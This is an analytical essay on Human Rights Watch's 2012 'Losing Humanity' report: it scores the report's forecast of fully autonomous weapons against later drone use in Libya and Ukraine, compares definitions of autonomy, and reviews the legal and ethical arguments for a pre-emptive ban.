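# Human Rights Watch's 2012 Forecast of Fully Autonomous Weapons

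## What the report predicted, and where the estimate came from

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* is a 50-page report on weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published it on 19 November 2012. Harvard Law School named Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both, as the lead author. The report cites an expert estimate that such weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. Human Rights Watch and the clinic called on governments to agree a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of the weapons before anyone had them, and to pass matching national laws.

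Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which limits how armed forces may fight and protects civilians from attack. Most of the diplomacy that followed took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols and makes decisions by consensus. More than thirteen years after the report, Human Rights Watch was still pressing governments to act through the CCW in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

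### Who is in the loop

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic sorted robotic weapons by a person's role in each attack. With a human in the loop, the machine can select a target and use force only when a person orders it to. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets on its own while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

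Steve Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, wrote in an article the day after publication that the armed drones then in use fell outside the proposed ban because they had a human in the loop, a remote operator who picked the target and decided when to fire. The organisation still objected to how governments used them.

The report uses "fully autonomous weapon" to mean any weapon with the human out of the loop, and also any weapon whose human supervisor has too little control to matter. The second half of the definition covers weapons that are supervised in name only. For example, an operator who has half a second to veto an attack, or a hundred machines to watch at once, has little chance to use an override button. The definition doesn't specify how much time or information the operator must have, so two people can agree on every fact about a weapon and still classify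 it differently. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) has the same problem, because it describes the weapons as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement", and classification then depends largely on what counts as "meaningful".

The definition also doesn't require a machine to be intelligent, accurate or lawful. A crude device that attacks whatever matches a stored pattern would qualify, as long as no person has a real say in the attack and the device works in the kind of setting described next.

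### Automatic and autonomous machines

Some weapons already looked fully autonomous in 2012 by the loop test alone. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at a missile without waiting for an order. Sailors can switch the gun off, but they have only seconds to judge each engagement. C-RAM is a system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11* (2011), a guide to British thinking on unmanned aircraft, that with both Phalanx and C-RAM there was "insufficient time for a human initiated response". The ministry thought the damage C-RAM could prevent justified any collateral damage its automatic mode might cause.

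Human Rights Watch nevertheless held that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". The claim depends on a distinction the report took from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield. In Sharkey's account, an automatic machine carries out a pre-set sequence of operations in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting cars in a factory. An autonomous machine also follows a program, but it works in open and unstructured surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. Phalanx counts as automatic because it detects a narrow class of fast-moving objects and responds in a fixed way. Human Rights Watch and the clinic treated it as a precursor to the weapons they wanted to ban.

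Sharkey's distinction is useful, but it depends on where a machine works as much as on how it works. The same gun with the same software could be automatic on the open sea and autonomous over a crowded street, with many settings in between. Military writers did not consistently distinguish the two words either. The British note calls C-RAM one of several "fully automated weapon systems" in its legal discussion, then a few pages later, under ethics, gives it as an example of "autonomous weapon systems". *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has a table of air defence systems "with autonomous engagement", a class that the 2012 report treats as automatic. The report's statement that no fully autonomous weapon existed was therefore correct by its own definitions but open to dispute under others. Israel's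 Harpy, a drone that hunts for radar transmitters, poses the same problem outside air defence.

### The wording of the forecast

Human Rights Watch made the estimate public in three forms within two days: a sentence in *Losing Humanity* (2012), the press release issued with the report, and Goose's article. The report's sentence also appears on the *Losing Humanity* page of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that later took up the call for a ban.

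| Text | Whose estimate | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, 19 November 2012 | "Some military and robotics experts" | Weapons "could be developed" | "within 20 to 30 years" |
| Press release, 19 November 2012 | "Many experts" | Full autonomy "could be achieved" | "in 20 to 30 years", or "even sooner" according to some |
| Goose's article, 20 November 2012 | "many experts" | Sophisticated weapons "may be fielded" | "within 20 or 30 years" |
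| Goose's article, on cruder weapons | Some of the same experts | Cruder versions "could be available" | "a matter of years not decades" |

In every version, Human Rights Watch relayed other people's judgement and made no forecast of its own. It reported no survey showing how many experts held the view or how many disagreed. It attributed the view to "some" experts in the report and to "many" in the press release of the same day, without giving new evidence for the change.

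The report also refers to developing the weapons, meaning that someone has built one that works, while Goose wrote of fielding them, meaning that an armed force has put them into service. Years of testing, legal review and procurement can separate the two, and a government may develop a weapon and then decide not to deploy it. Development is the fairer test of the forecast because the report is the more carefully considered text and the one that other groups repeated.

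In the article, Goose applied "years not decades" only to cruder versions, and kept 20 or 30 years for sophisticated ones. Quoted alone, the phrase makes it look as if Human Rights Watch had shortened its estimate overnight. The report's single sentence does not distinguish between the two sorts of weapon, which matters because the definition of a fully autonomous weapon covers both.

No version of the estimate includes a probability. Counting from 2012, 20 to 30 years means 2032 to 2042, but because the estimate says "could", the experts could still maintain that such a weapon had been possible even if none had appeared by 2042. An earlier arrival would not contradict the report either, because "within" sets only an outer limit. The press release's "in 20 to 30 years" comes closer to naming a period.

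### The dates behind the estimate

The report cites no expert or study in the sentence that makes the forecast. Readers have to look for evidence in the first chapter, which reviews the technology and cites several military documents that give dates. Those dates refer to different things, and some look weaker when read in the original documents.

The most striking statement comes from the US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study of research priorities by the service's Chief Scientist, Werner Dahm. Dahm wrote that by 2030 machine capabilities would have grown so much that humans would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". The sentence opens a passage on augmenting human performance, not on weapons selecting targets. Dahm was concerned that people could not keep up with the volume of data and the speed of decision that machines made possible, and he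 proposed remedies ranging from better interfaces to drugs and implants. He also stated that the study was "neither a prediction of the future nor a forecast" and that its conclusions were not necessarily the Air Force's official position.

We should not give that disclaimer too much weight, because Dahm was less guarded in person. In an Air Force news article, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*, Mayer (2010) reported that Dahm told a symposium that people still outperformed machines but that by 2030 this was "absolutely not going to be the case". Human Rights Watch therefore had good reason to think that Dahm believed the date.

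Just before the passage on human performance, Dahm wrote that engineers could already build systems with "immense levels of autonomy" but had no means of certifying them. A highly adaptive machine can meet so many combinations of inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and errors in the rest go undetected. Developing the theory needed to verify such machines might take most of a decade or longer. Dahm warned that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding them without certification. On this account, the date of the first fully autonomous weapon depends heavily on how much verification its owner demands, and an armed force that demanded little could have one well before 2030.

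The report took two further dates from the British doctrine note: artificial intelligence in 5 to 15 years, and fully autonomous swarms in 2025. The first was the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of other people's estimates. The ministry wrote in 2011 that "the consensus seems to lie" between those limits, or 2016 to 2026, and added that some estimates were far later. In another chapter, it called the development of artificial intelligence "uncertain and unlikely before the next 2 epochs", where an epoch is a five-year planning period.

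The second date comes from a chart that the ministry borrowed from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The chart ranks unmanned systems on ten levels, from remotely guided aircraft at the bottom to fully autonomous swarms at the top. The intermediate levels are skills such as replanning a route in flight, adapting to failures and coordinating a group. They measure how well aircraft manage themselves, not whether a person must approve an attack. The ministry warned in a footnote that the chart's definition of autonomy differed from its own.

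The ministry's definition was far more demanding than the report's. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction" and understand its situation as well as a human being would. A machine that followed rules, however complex, counted as automated. A drone that found and killed people with no human involvement would therefore not be autonomous under the ministry's definition if it followed rules, but Human Rights Watch would call the same drone fully autonomous if it worked in an open setting. The estimate of 5 to 15 years was for machines that met the ministry's definition.

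The ministry thought the lower bar could be met much sooner. Once an aircraft could search an area for a type of target and report what it found, letting it fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". Where targets were easy to tell apart and little else was around, the ministry said, "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now", and it cited data from two existing missile programmes, Brimstone and ALARM. It expected serious difficulty in towns and along coasts, where distinguishing civilians from combatants and weighing civilian harm against military gain would require sophisticated judgement. It also said it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons.

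The note had limited standing as a statement of British policy. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, Shields explained that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine so that they can keep pace with a fast-moving subject. The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the note, and its page for *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* refers readers to a successor.

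The report's notes also cite the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011), a US military plan for ground robots, as the source for "full-autonomy packages" by 2020. The phrase could describe a vehicle that drives itself as well as one that picks its own targets, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Human Rights Watch and the clinic cautioned that machines with human-level intelligence might arrive much later than all these dates, or might never come.

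None of these documents contains the figure of 20 to 30 years. Their dates are 2016 to 2026, 2020, 2025 and 2030, all before 2032, the earliest year in the forecast. The estimate may have been a compromise between the military planners' dates and the sceptics' doubts, or it may have come from conversations with specialists; the forecast's wording fits either explanation. The papers better support the distinction Goose drew a day later. By 2011, British and American defence officials thought a machine that fired without human approval was technically within reach, but they expected a long wait for one that could judge a complicated scene or be certified as safe.

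## Has such a weapon been used? Loitering munitions in Libya and Ukraine

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons with a human supervisor who can step in. Armed forces had already used weapons that met this definition for years, although Human Rights Watch had just told governments that fully autonomous weapons did not exist.

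Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the directive's supervised autonomous weapons, when limited to local defence, matched what its own report called automatic defences, such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome.

### Four definitions

The Defense Department reissued the directive in January 2023 and dropped the word "human" before "operator". Sari (2026) points out that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it seems to. Both versions also have a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a missile that chases a tank chosen by its gunner.

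The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described autonomous weapons to CCW states in August 2021. Rešlová reproduces the statement in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the laws of war. After someone activates such a weapon, it attacks when its sensors match something in its surroundings to a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The ICRC said that armed forces already had such weapons and mostly used them against military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision.

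The newest definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which CCW states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates its adoption to 4 September 2026. In November 2024, the draft covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) no longer contained "and/or", so a system had to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Under that draft, a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

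A few hours before the final version was adopted, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained how to read it. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. The people planning an attack make the choice themselves if they pick out a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation, but the weapon falls under the definition if they give it a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack.

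| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | If a supervisor can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| *Losing Humanity*, 2012 | It selects and attacks targets with no human input, in an open setting | It does not count, provided the supervision is real |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without an operator's further intervention | It counts |
| ICRC, 2021 | Once activated, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a target profile | It counts |
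| GGE, 2026 | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention | It counts if it can also act without the supervisor |

The 2012 definition is the narrowest of the four, but none of them separates weapons that attack people from weapons that attack equipment. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft definition but objected that the accompanying rules did not ban targeting people.

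### The Harpy

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. The classic example is Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences. According to a 2021 Verge article by James Vincent, which Rešlová also reproduces, a crew launches the Harpy from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours. It scans for air defence radar emissions and drops onto any radar it finds.

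The Harpy is autonomous under the directive because it selects the radar itself after the crew chooses the area. It also fits the ICRC's description, since the radar signal serves as the target profile, and the GGE's description, since the crew has given it a class of targets. Its manufacturer calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

*Losing Humanity* nevertheless listed the Harpy as a precursor, which seems inconsistent with the report's definition. Nobody takes part in the attack after launch, and the drone searches a wide area of enemy territory, which is hardly a structured setting. The best defence of the classification is that the Harpy reacts to one distinctive signal in a fixed way, much as Phalanx does, but the definition does not exclude weapons with simple sensors. On a plain reading, the report should have counted the Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon, so a weapon of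 the kind it forecast already existed.

Vincent noted that if the Harpy counts as a killer robot because it targets combatants without oversight, then so does a land mine. The Harpy, which targets radar, also differs in practice from the weapons that most worried campaigners. Zachary Kallenborn, an American national security researcher, told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a powerful radar in their backpack, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

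### Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is much closer to those weapons. It is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that can dive onto a target and explode. STM advertised that the drone used machine learning to respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu contrasted it with the Harpy because the Kargu-2 was designed for use against people.

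The evidence that anyone used the Kargu-2 autonomously comes from two paragraphs of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel monitored the arms embargo on Libya, where Turkey was supporting the Government of National Accord against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The government began an offensive on 27 March 2020. In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

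That sentence describes the weapons' programming. It doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone without a data link, and the "or" in the preceding sentence leaves unclear which machines carried out which attacks. The Panel also classified the Kargu-2 inconsistently. In its table of embargo violations, it listed the drone as a "loitering munition", the same label it gave to a Harpy.

The Panel did not report any deaths from an autonomous attack either. Paragraph 64 mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems and most naturally refers to those systems, though Vincent took it to refer to Haftar's forces in general. Crews may have died with the Pantsirs, but the Panel did not say so.

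Even the date is uncertain. KPBS's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, an NPR story, placed the attack in March 2020. The Panel dated only the start of the offensive to March, and its table lists 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2. The Panel's sources for this part of the report included confidential military contacts and social media commentary, so outsiders can't easily check the account.

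Kallenborn brought the passage to wide attention in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2021, writing that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on artificial intelligence. Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical, saying that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously "but we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald added that long-range missiles and howitzers had been firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

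STM denied the story. The EurAsian Times (2021), relaying an interview in Nikkei Asia, reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. Güleryüz said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. This is hard to reconcile with the Panel's account, since an operator with no data link could not cancel anything. Both accounts could be true if the drone had two modes, as the EurAsian Times reported. STM also had an obvious interest in denying that its product had killed people unsupervised. It has since been more open about autonomy, and its website says that drones in its swarm system detect targets and "autonomously execute coordinated attacks".

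McDonald's doubt is the sounder position on the public evidence. Wreckage or video would probably not settle the question, because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Mission logs or testimony from the operators might. A Kargu-2 capable of selecting its own targets would meet the GGE's definition whichever mode the crew had used. The 2012 report classified weapons by the person's role in the attack, so the mode is decisive for its forecast.

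### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to make drones less dependent on their pilots. The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its camera feed over a radio link. Jammers near the target can drown out that link, and hills, trees and buildings often block it as the drone descends, so the pilot is most likely to lose control in the last few seconds of flight.

Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack even if jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it. Because a person has still chosen the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive and falls outside the 2012 definition. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, only a drone that can choose one for itself can still attack. Jamming therefore pushes developers first towards terminal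 guidance and then towards drones that select their own targets. A pilot can instead control a drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and stay in control to the end. Both armies have flown large numbers of these drones since 2024.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the source of the best-known figures on terminal guidance. Bondar reported that autonomous navigation in the final approach raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. One or two drones could then do a job that had taken eight or nine. These figures explain why armies want the software, but they don't measure how well a drone would choose targets. Bondar found that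 Ukraine had automated particular functions, while people still made the decision to attack.

Such drones were then a small part of the Ukrainian arsenal. Bondar put purchases of AI-enabled drones at about 10,000 in 2024, when Ukraine made close to two million drones of all kinds. The numbers then grew quickly. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The kits help a drone follow and hit a target that its pilot has picked, so even a large number of them would not fulfil the forecast.

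Claims that drones choose their own targets are rarer, and they mostly come from parties that stand to benefit from them. In October 2023 David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout had found and attacked targets without human involvement, on a small scale. His source was the manufacturer, which said the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. The targets were vehicles, not soldiers. If the account is accurate, the Saker Scout fully meets the 2012 definition, because it chose targets in open country and nobody approved the attack. No independent observer has confirmed the account, though the manufacturer is at least a more direct source than the Panel's passage on Libya.

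Russian operators of the Lancet, a widely used loitering munition, normally find a target on video and lock the drone onto it. The manufacturer, ZALA, has said that a newer version can find targets by itself. Published strike videos show the software staying locked on a target, which is terminal guidance, but they can't show whether a person or the software chose that target.

The V2U is a stronger candidate. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described it as a Russian attack drone whose main feature was searching for and selecting targets autonomously, and said that Russian forces were using it in the Sumy region. The agency had examined the drone's components, including an onboard computer powerful enough for image recognition. This hardware makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show how often the Russians let the drone choose its own targets, and Ukraine had reasons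 to make Russian weapons sound alarming.

Press accounts from late 2026 are compatible with this patchy record. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) stated flatly that countries were already using weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human involvement, which is true of the Harpy alone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report from 21 November, said activists reported that drones able to strike independently had been used a few times in conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out. It did not name the conflicts.

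### Scoring the forecast

The military estimates behind the forecast have a mixed record. The American plan for "full-autonomy packages" on ground robots by 2020 was too optimistic. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions with ground robots and drones instead of infantry, but people operated the machines by remote control. The chart in the British doctrine note, which forecast fully autonomous swarms for 2025, was more accurate. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to let small groups of drones coordinate their own attacks. A person still authorised each strike, but the chart's levels did not depend on that. Groups of a few drones are a modest version of the swarms in the chart.

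Of the readings of the 20-to-30-year forecast in the table below, the second is closest to what Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic defined, if we accept their decision to leave out the Harpy. The third is stricter than the forecast, which was about development rather than routine use. The fourth adds an ability that the two groups thought a weapon would need to obey the laws of war, but their definition did not require it.

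| Reading of "fully autonomous weapon" | Met by November 2026? | Evidence | Against 2032 to 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weapon that selects its own targets | Yes, before 2012 | The Harpy, developed in the 1980s | Already met when the report came out |
| A weapon that selects targets by machine vision in open settings | Probably, in 2023 | The maker's account of the Saker Scout; 2020 if the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya | 9 to 19 years early |
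| Routine use of such weapons against people | No | Activists' reports of a few independent strikes, relayed by ABC News | Still open |
| A weapon with human-level judgement of whom it may attack | No | No armed force or manufacturer has publicly demonstrated one | Still open |

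## The argument for a ban before the weapons exist

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, argued for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It predicted that the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military gain. It also argued that they would lack compassion and make wars easier to start, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for their unlawful killings, and that governments would be reluctant to give them up after paying to develop them.

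Lawyers began to object within a week. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote a detailed reply, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), in which he called the proposed ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". The two groups answered him and other critics, objection by objection, in Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014).

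### Telling civilians from combatants

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Many fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers often have to judge people by what they seem to intend. Human Rights Watch and the clinic gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, and would hold fire. A machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and attack. On this view, better sensors would not solve the problem, because the machine would have to understand what the three people intend to see that they are harmless.

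The example is a good objection to a machine that classifies people by shape and movement, which is what engineers could build in 2012. General-purpose AI models can now describe what the people in a photograph are doing and how they seem to feel. Such a model would have a good chance of recognising this scene in a clear picture. But a small attack drone gets a worse view and carries a smaller computer, and enemies will try to fool it. The premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2012, though nobody has shown it to be false.

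Schmitt's main objection holds even if the machines never improve. The laws of war ban some weapons outright, such as biological weapons, and separately ban certain uses of lawful weapons, such as shooting a civilian with a rifle. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody could aim it lawfully in the circumstances it is meant for. Iraq's use of inaccurate Scud missiles against cities in 1991 was unlawful, but the same missiles could lawfully be fired at troops in open desert. Schmitt argued that, likewise, a machine that cannot recognise a civilian at all could lawfully attack tanks in remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. A machine meant for cities would be unlawful unless it could tell civilians from combatants.

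Human Rights Watch replied that defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about empty deserts, and that armed forces then used the weapons widely in populated areas. This is a good reason for a ban, but in giving it Human Rights Watch concedes Schmitt's point that, under existing law, an inability to distinguish doesn't make every fully autonomous weapon unlawful. The remaining disagreement is whether armed forces would use such weapons only where they are lawful.

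### Weighing harm against advantage

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers usually ask whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that no programmer could write down in advance what would be reasonable in every situation a machine might encounter.

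Schmitt thought a machine could do half of the calculation, the estimate of civilian harm. Armed forces already use a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which predicts civilian casualties from factors such as a weapon's precision, its blast and the construction of nearby buildings. Schmitt accepted that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future, because the value of a target changes with the state of the battle, and proposed that people make the value judgement beforehand. They would set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for destroying a tank and let the machine raise it under specified conditions, for example if it found a concentration of tanks.

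Human Rights Watch replied that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. The commander who launches the machine relies on a programmer's predictions about conditions that may have changed by the time it fires. This objection is strongest against weapons that search large inhabited areas for a long time, because a great deal can change in a town over several hours. It is weak against short attacks on military equipment, such as a ten-minute mission against a column of tanks, when little is likely to change.

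Human Rights Watch and the clinic also relied on military necessity, the principle that armed forces may use only the force they need for a legitimate military purpose. A machine that had shot a soldier might be unable to tell whether the soldier was badly wounded, slightly hurt or pretending, and might fire again without need. Schmitt answered that necessity underlies the laws of war as a whole and is not a separate test. His answer does not protect the wounded soldier from the machine's mistake, and either way the law forbids attacking people who are out of the fight or surrendering. The problem also arises in Schmitt's example of a desert without civilians, where soldiers can still surrender.

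The last legal argument concerns the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Schmitt read it as a backup for cases that treaties didn't cover, and thought that modern treaties had left few of these. Human Rights Watch pointed out that no treaty dealt specifically with autonomy in weapons. As evidence of public conscience, it cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 per cent of those with a view opposed the weapons. Among active-duty military personnel the figure was 73 per cent, though a national sample of that size would normally include very few of them. A poll of one country is also weak evidence of the conscience of humanity as a whole. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful or only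 helps them interpret other rules.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building the laws of war into the robot's software. His "ethical governor" is a program that checks a robot's decision to fire before the weapon can be used. It first blocks any attack that would break a rule, such as the ban on targeting civilians, or that the robot's orders do not require. It then tests proportionality by assigning numbers to the likely military effect and the likely civilian damage. It permits the shot only if the expected damage is acceptable for that target, and it looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm.

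The design depends on abilities that are in dispute. A rule against shooting civilians is useful only if the robot can identify a civilian, and the second step requires a numerical value for military advantage. Arkin acknowledged "daunting problems".

Arkin argued more broadly that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it has no reason to shoot first when in doubt, and it doesn't take revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need. Schmitt added the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

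Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, set out this argument fairly in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. According to its proponents, the yardstick should be the conduct of the people who would otherwise decide, which Heyns noted "is not always a very high standard". A robot could approach an unknown person and return fire only if attacked. Heyns even raised the possibility that armed forces might be obliged to use robots that complied with the law better than people did. Benjamin Wittes, an editor of the legal blog Lawfare, put the point most bluntly in the title of Wittes (2012), *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?*

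If the aim is to reduce civilian deaths, autonomous weapons should be judged against human conduct, but in the conditions where they will be used. Even a better average could hide a new danger. Every copy of a machine shares the same faults, so a software error, unlike one frightened soldier's mistake, could be repeated across a whole fleet before anyone noticed. Heyns thought a robot that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

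### Compassion and the cost of war

Human Rights Watch and the clinic held that emotion restrains killing as well as causing it. In 2014 they cited the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War usually fired at the enemy. Historians have questioned whether Marshall had the data for this figure. Even if the figure were accurate, reluctance to shoot enemy soldiers would be only indirect evidence of how troops treat civilians.

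Schmitt replied that unchecked emotion had led to horrendous suffering in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that Human Rights Watch was remarkably self-confident in ranking human empathy above human fear. Neither side produced evidence of emotion's net effect. The two groups had a stronger argument about dictators. Troops ordered to fire on their own people sometimes refuse, and a government with enough autonomous weapons would not have to worry about that. This argument requires only that some soldiers will disobey at decisive moments, not that soldiers are kinder than machines on average.

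The same premise includes the political claim that leaders who risk no troops of their own will go to war more readily, and that civilians will suffer more of the harm. Schmitt answered that nothing in the laws of war obliges an attacker to accept risk. That is true, but the worry is about decisions to start wars, which a different body of law governs. A more awkward problem is that Human Rights Watch itself argued in 2014, in a reply on soldiers' safety, that remotely piloted drones already protect troops while leaving a person in control. If so, removing that person makes war little safer for the attacker and gives leaders little extra reason to start one.

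### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

Suppose a fully autonomous weapon kills a group of civilians in an attack that no reasonable person would have made. Human Rights Watch and the clinic considered four candidates for who could be held responsible.

- **The commander** is liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A commander could not have foreseen an unexpected attack, and cannot punish a machine.
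- **The programmer** would be guilty of deliberately writing software to commit war crimes, but probably not of failing to predict how it would behave in every situation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow compared this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The manufacturer** might face a civil suit. American law generally shields defence contractors from such claims, and few victims of war could afford to bring one.
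- **The robot** cannot suffer, so punishing it would neither deter anyone nor give victims any sense of justice.

Schmitt thought the argument began from a false premise, because a lack of human control over a particular attack does not mean that nobody is responsible for it. An operator who sends a machine that can't recognise civilians into a crowded area commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a superior who orders it. Human Rights Watch agreed about that case. It was concerned about a weapon that someone designed and deployed in good faith but that did something nobody expected.

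The gap is therefore narrower than *Losing Humanity* suggested. Criminal law often punishes nobody for a genuine accident with an ordinary weapon either. Autonomy could make such cases common, with the relevant knowledge divided among so many people that none of them knows enough to be guilty. Heyns warned that if nobody could be responsible for a weapon's effects, its use should be considered unlawful. But he also suggested that governments could assign responsibility before deployment, split it among several people, amend the rules on command responsibility or rely more on the liability of states. Human Rights Watch later returned to the subject in a 38-page study that covers both criminal and civil law, according to the organization's *Reviewing the Record* (2019). Better AI might make unexpected attacks rarer, but settling who is responsible for them would require a change in the law.

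### The objection that better machines would not meet

Heyns asked whether it would be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. If so, Heyns wrote, no level of technical performance could justify using them. A person should have to make the decision and bear the moral weight of each death, including the deaths of enemy soldiers.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) expresses a similar idea in terms of dignity: a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means. It also extends the case to policing, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Policing has no equivalent of Schmitt's empty desert. Human Rights Watch and the clinic returned to the dignity argument, which does not depend on what AI can do, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

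Critics of the dignity argument can reply that soldiers already use artillery and bombs to kill people they have never individually chosen. Its defenders must then explain why firing a shell at a trench respects the victims more than using a drone that selects one of them. They can say that the gunner at least decided to fire at those people at that time. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argued that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than opponents of the weapons usually allow, but that such targeting still fails to respect an enemy's humanity.

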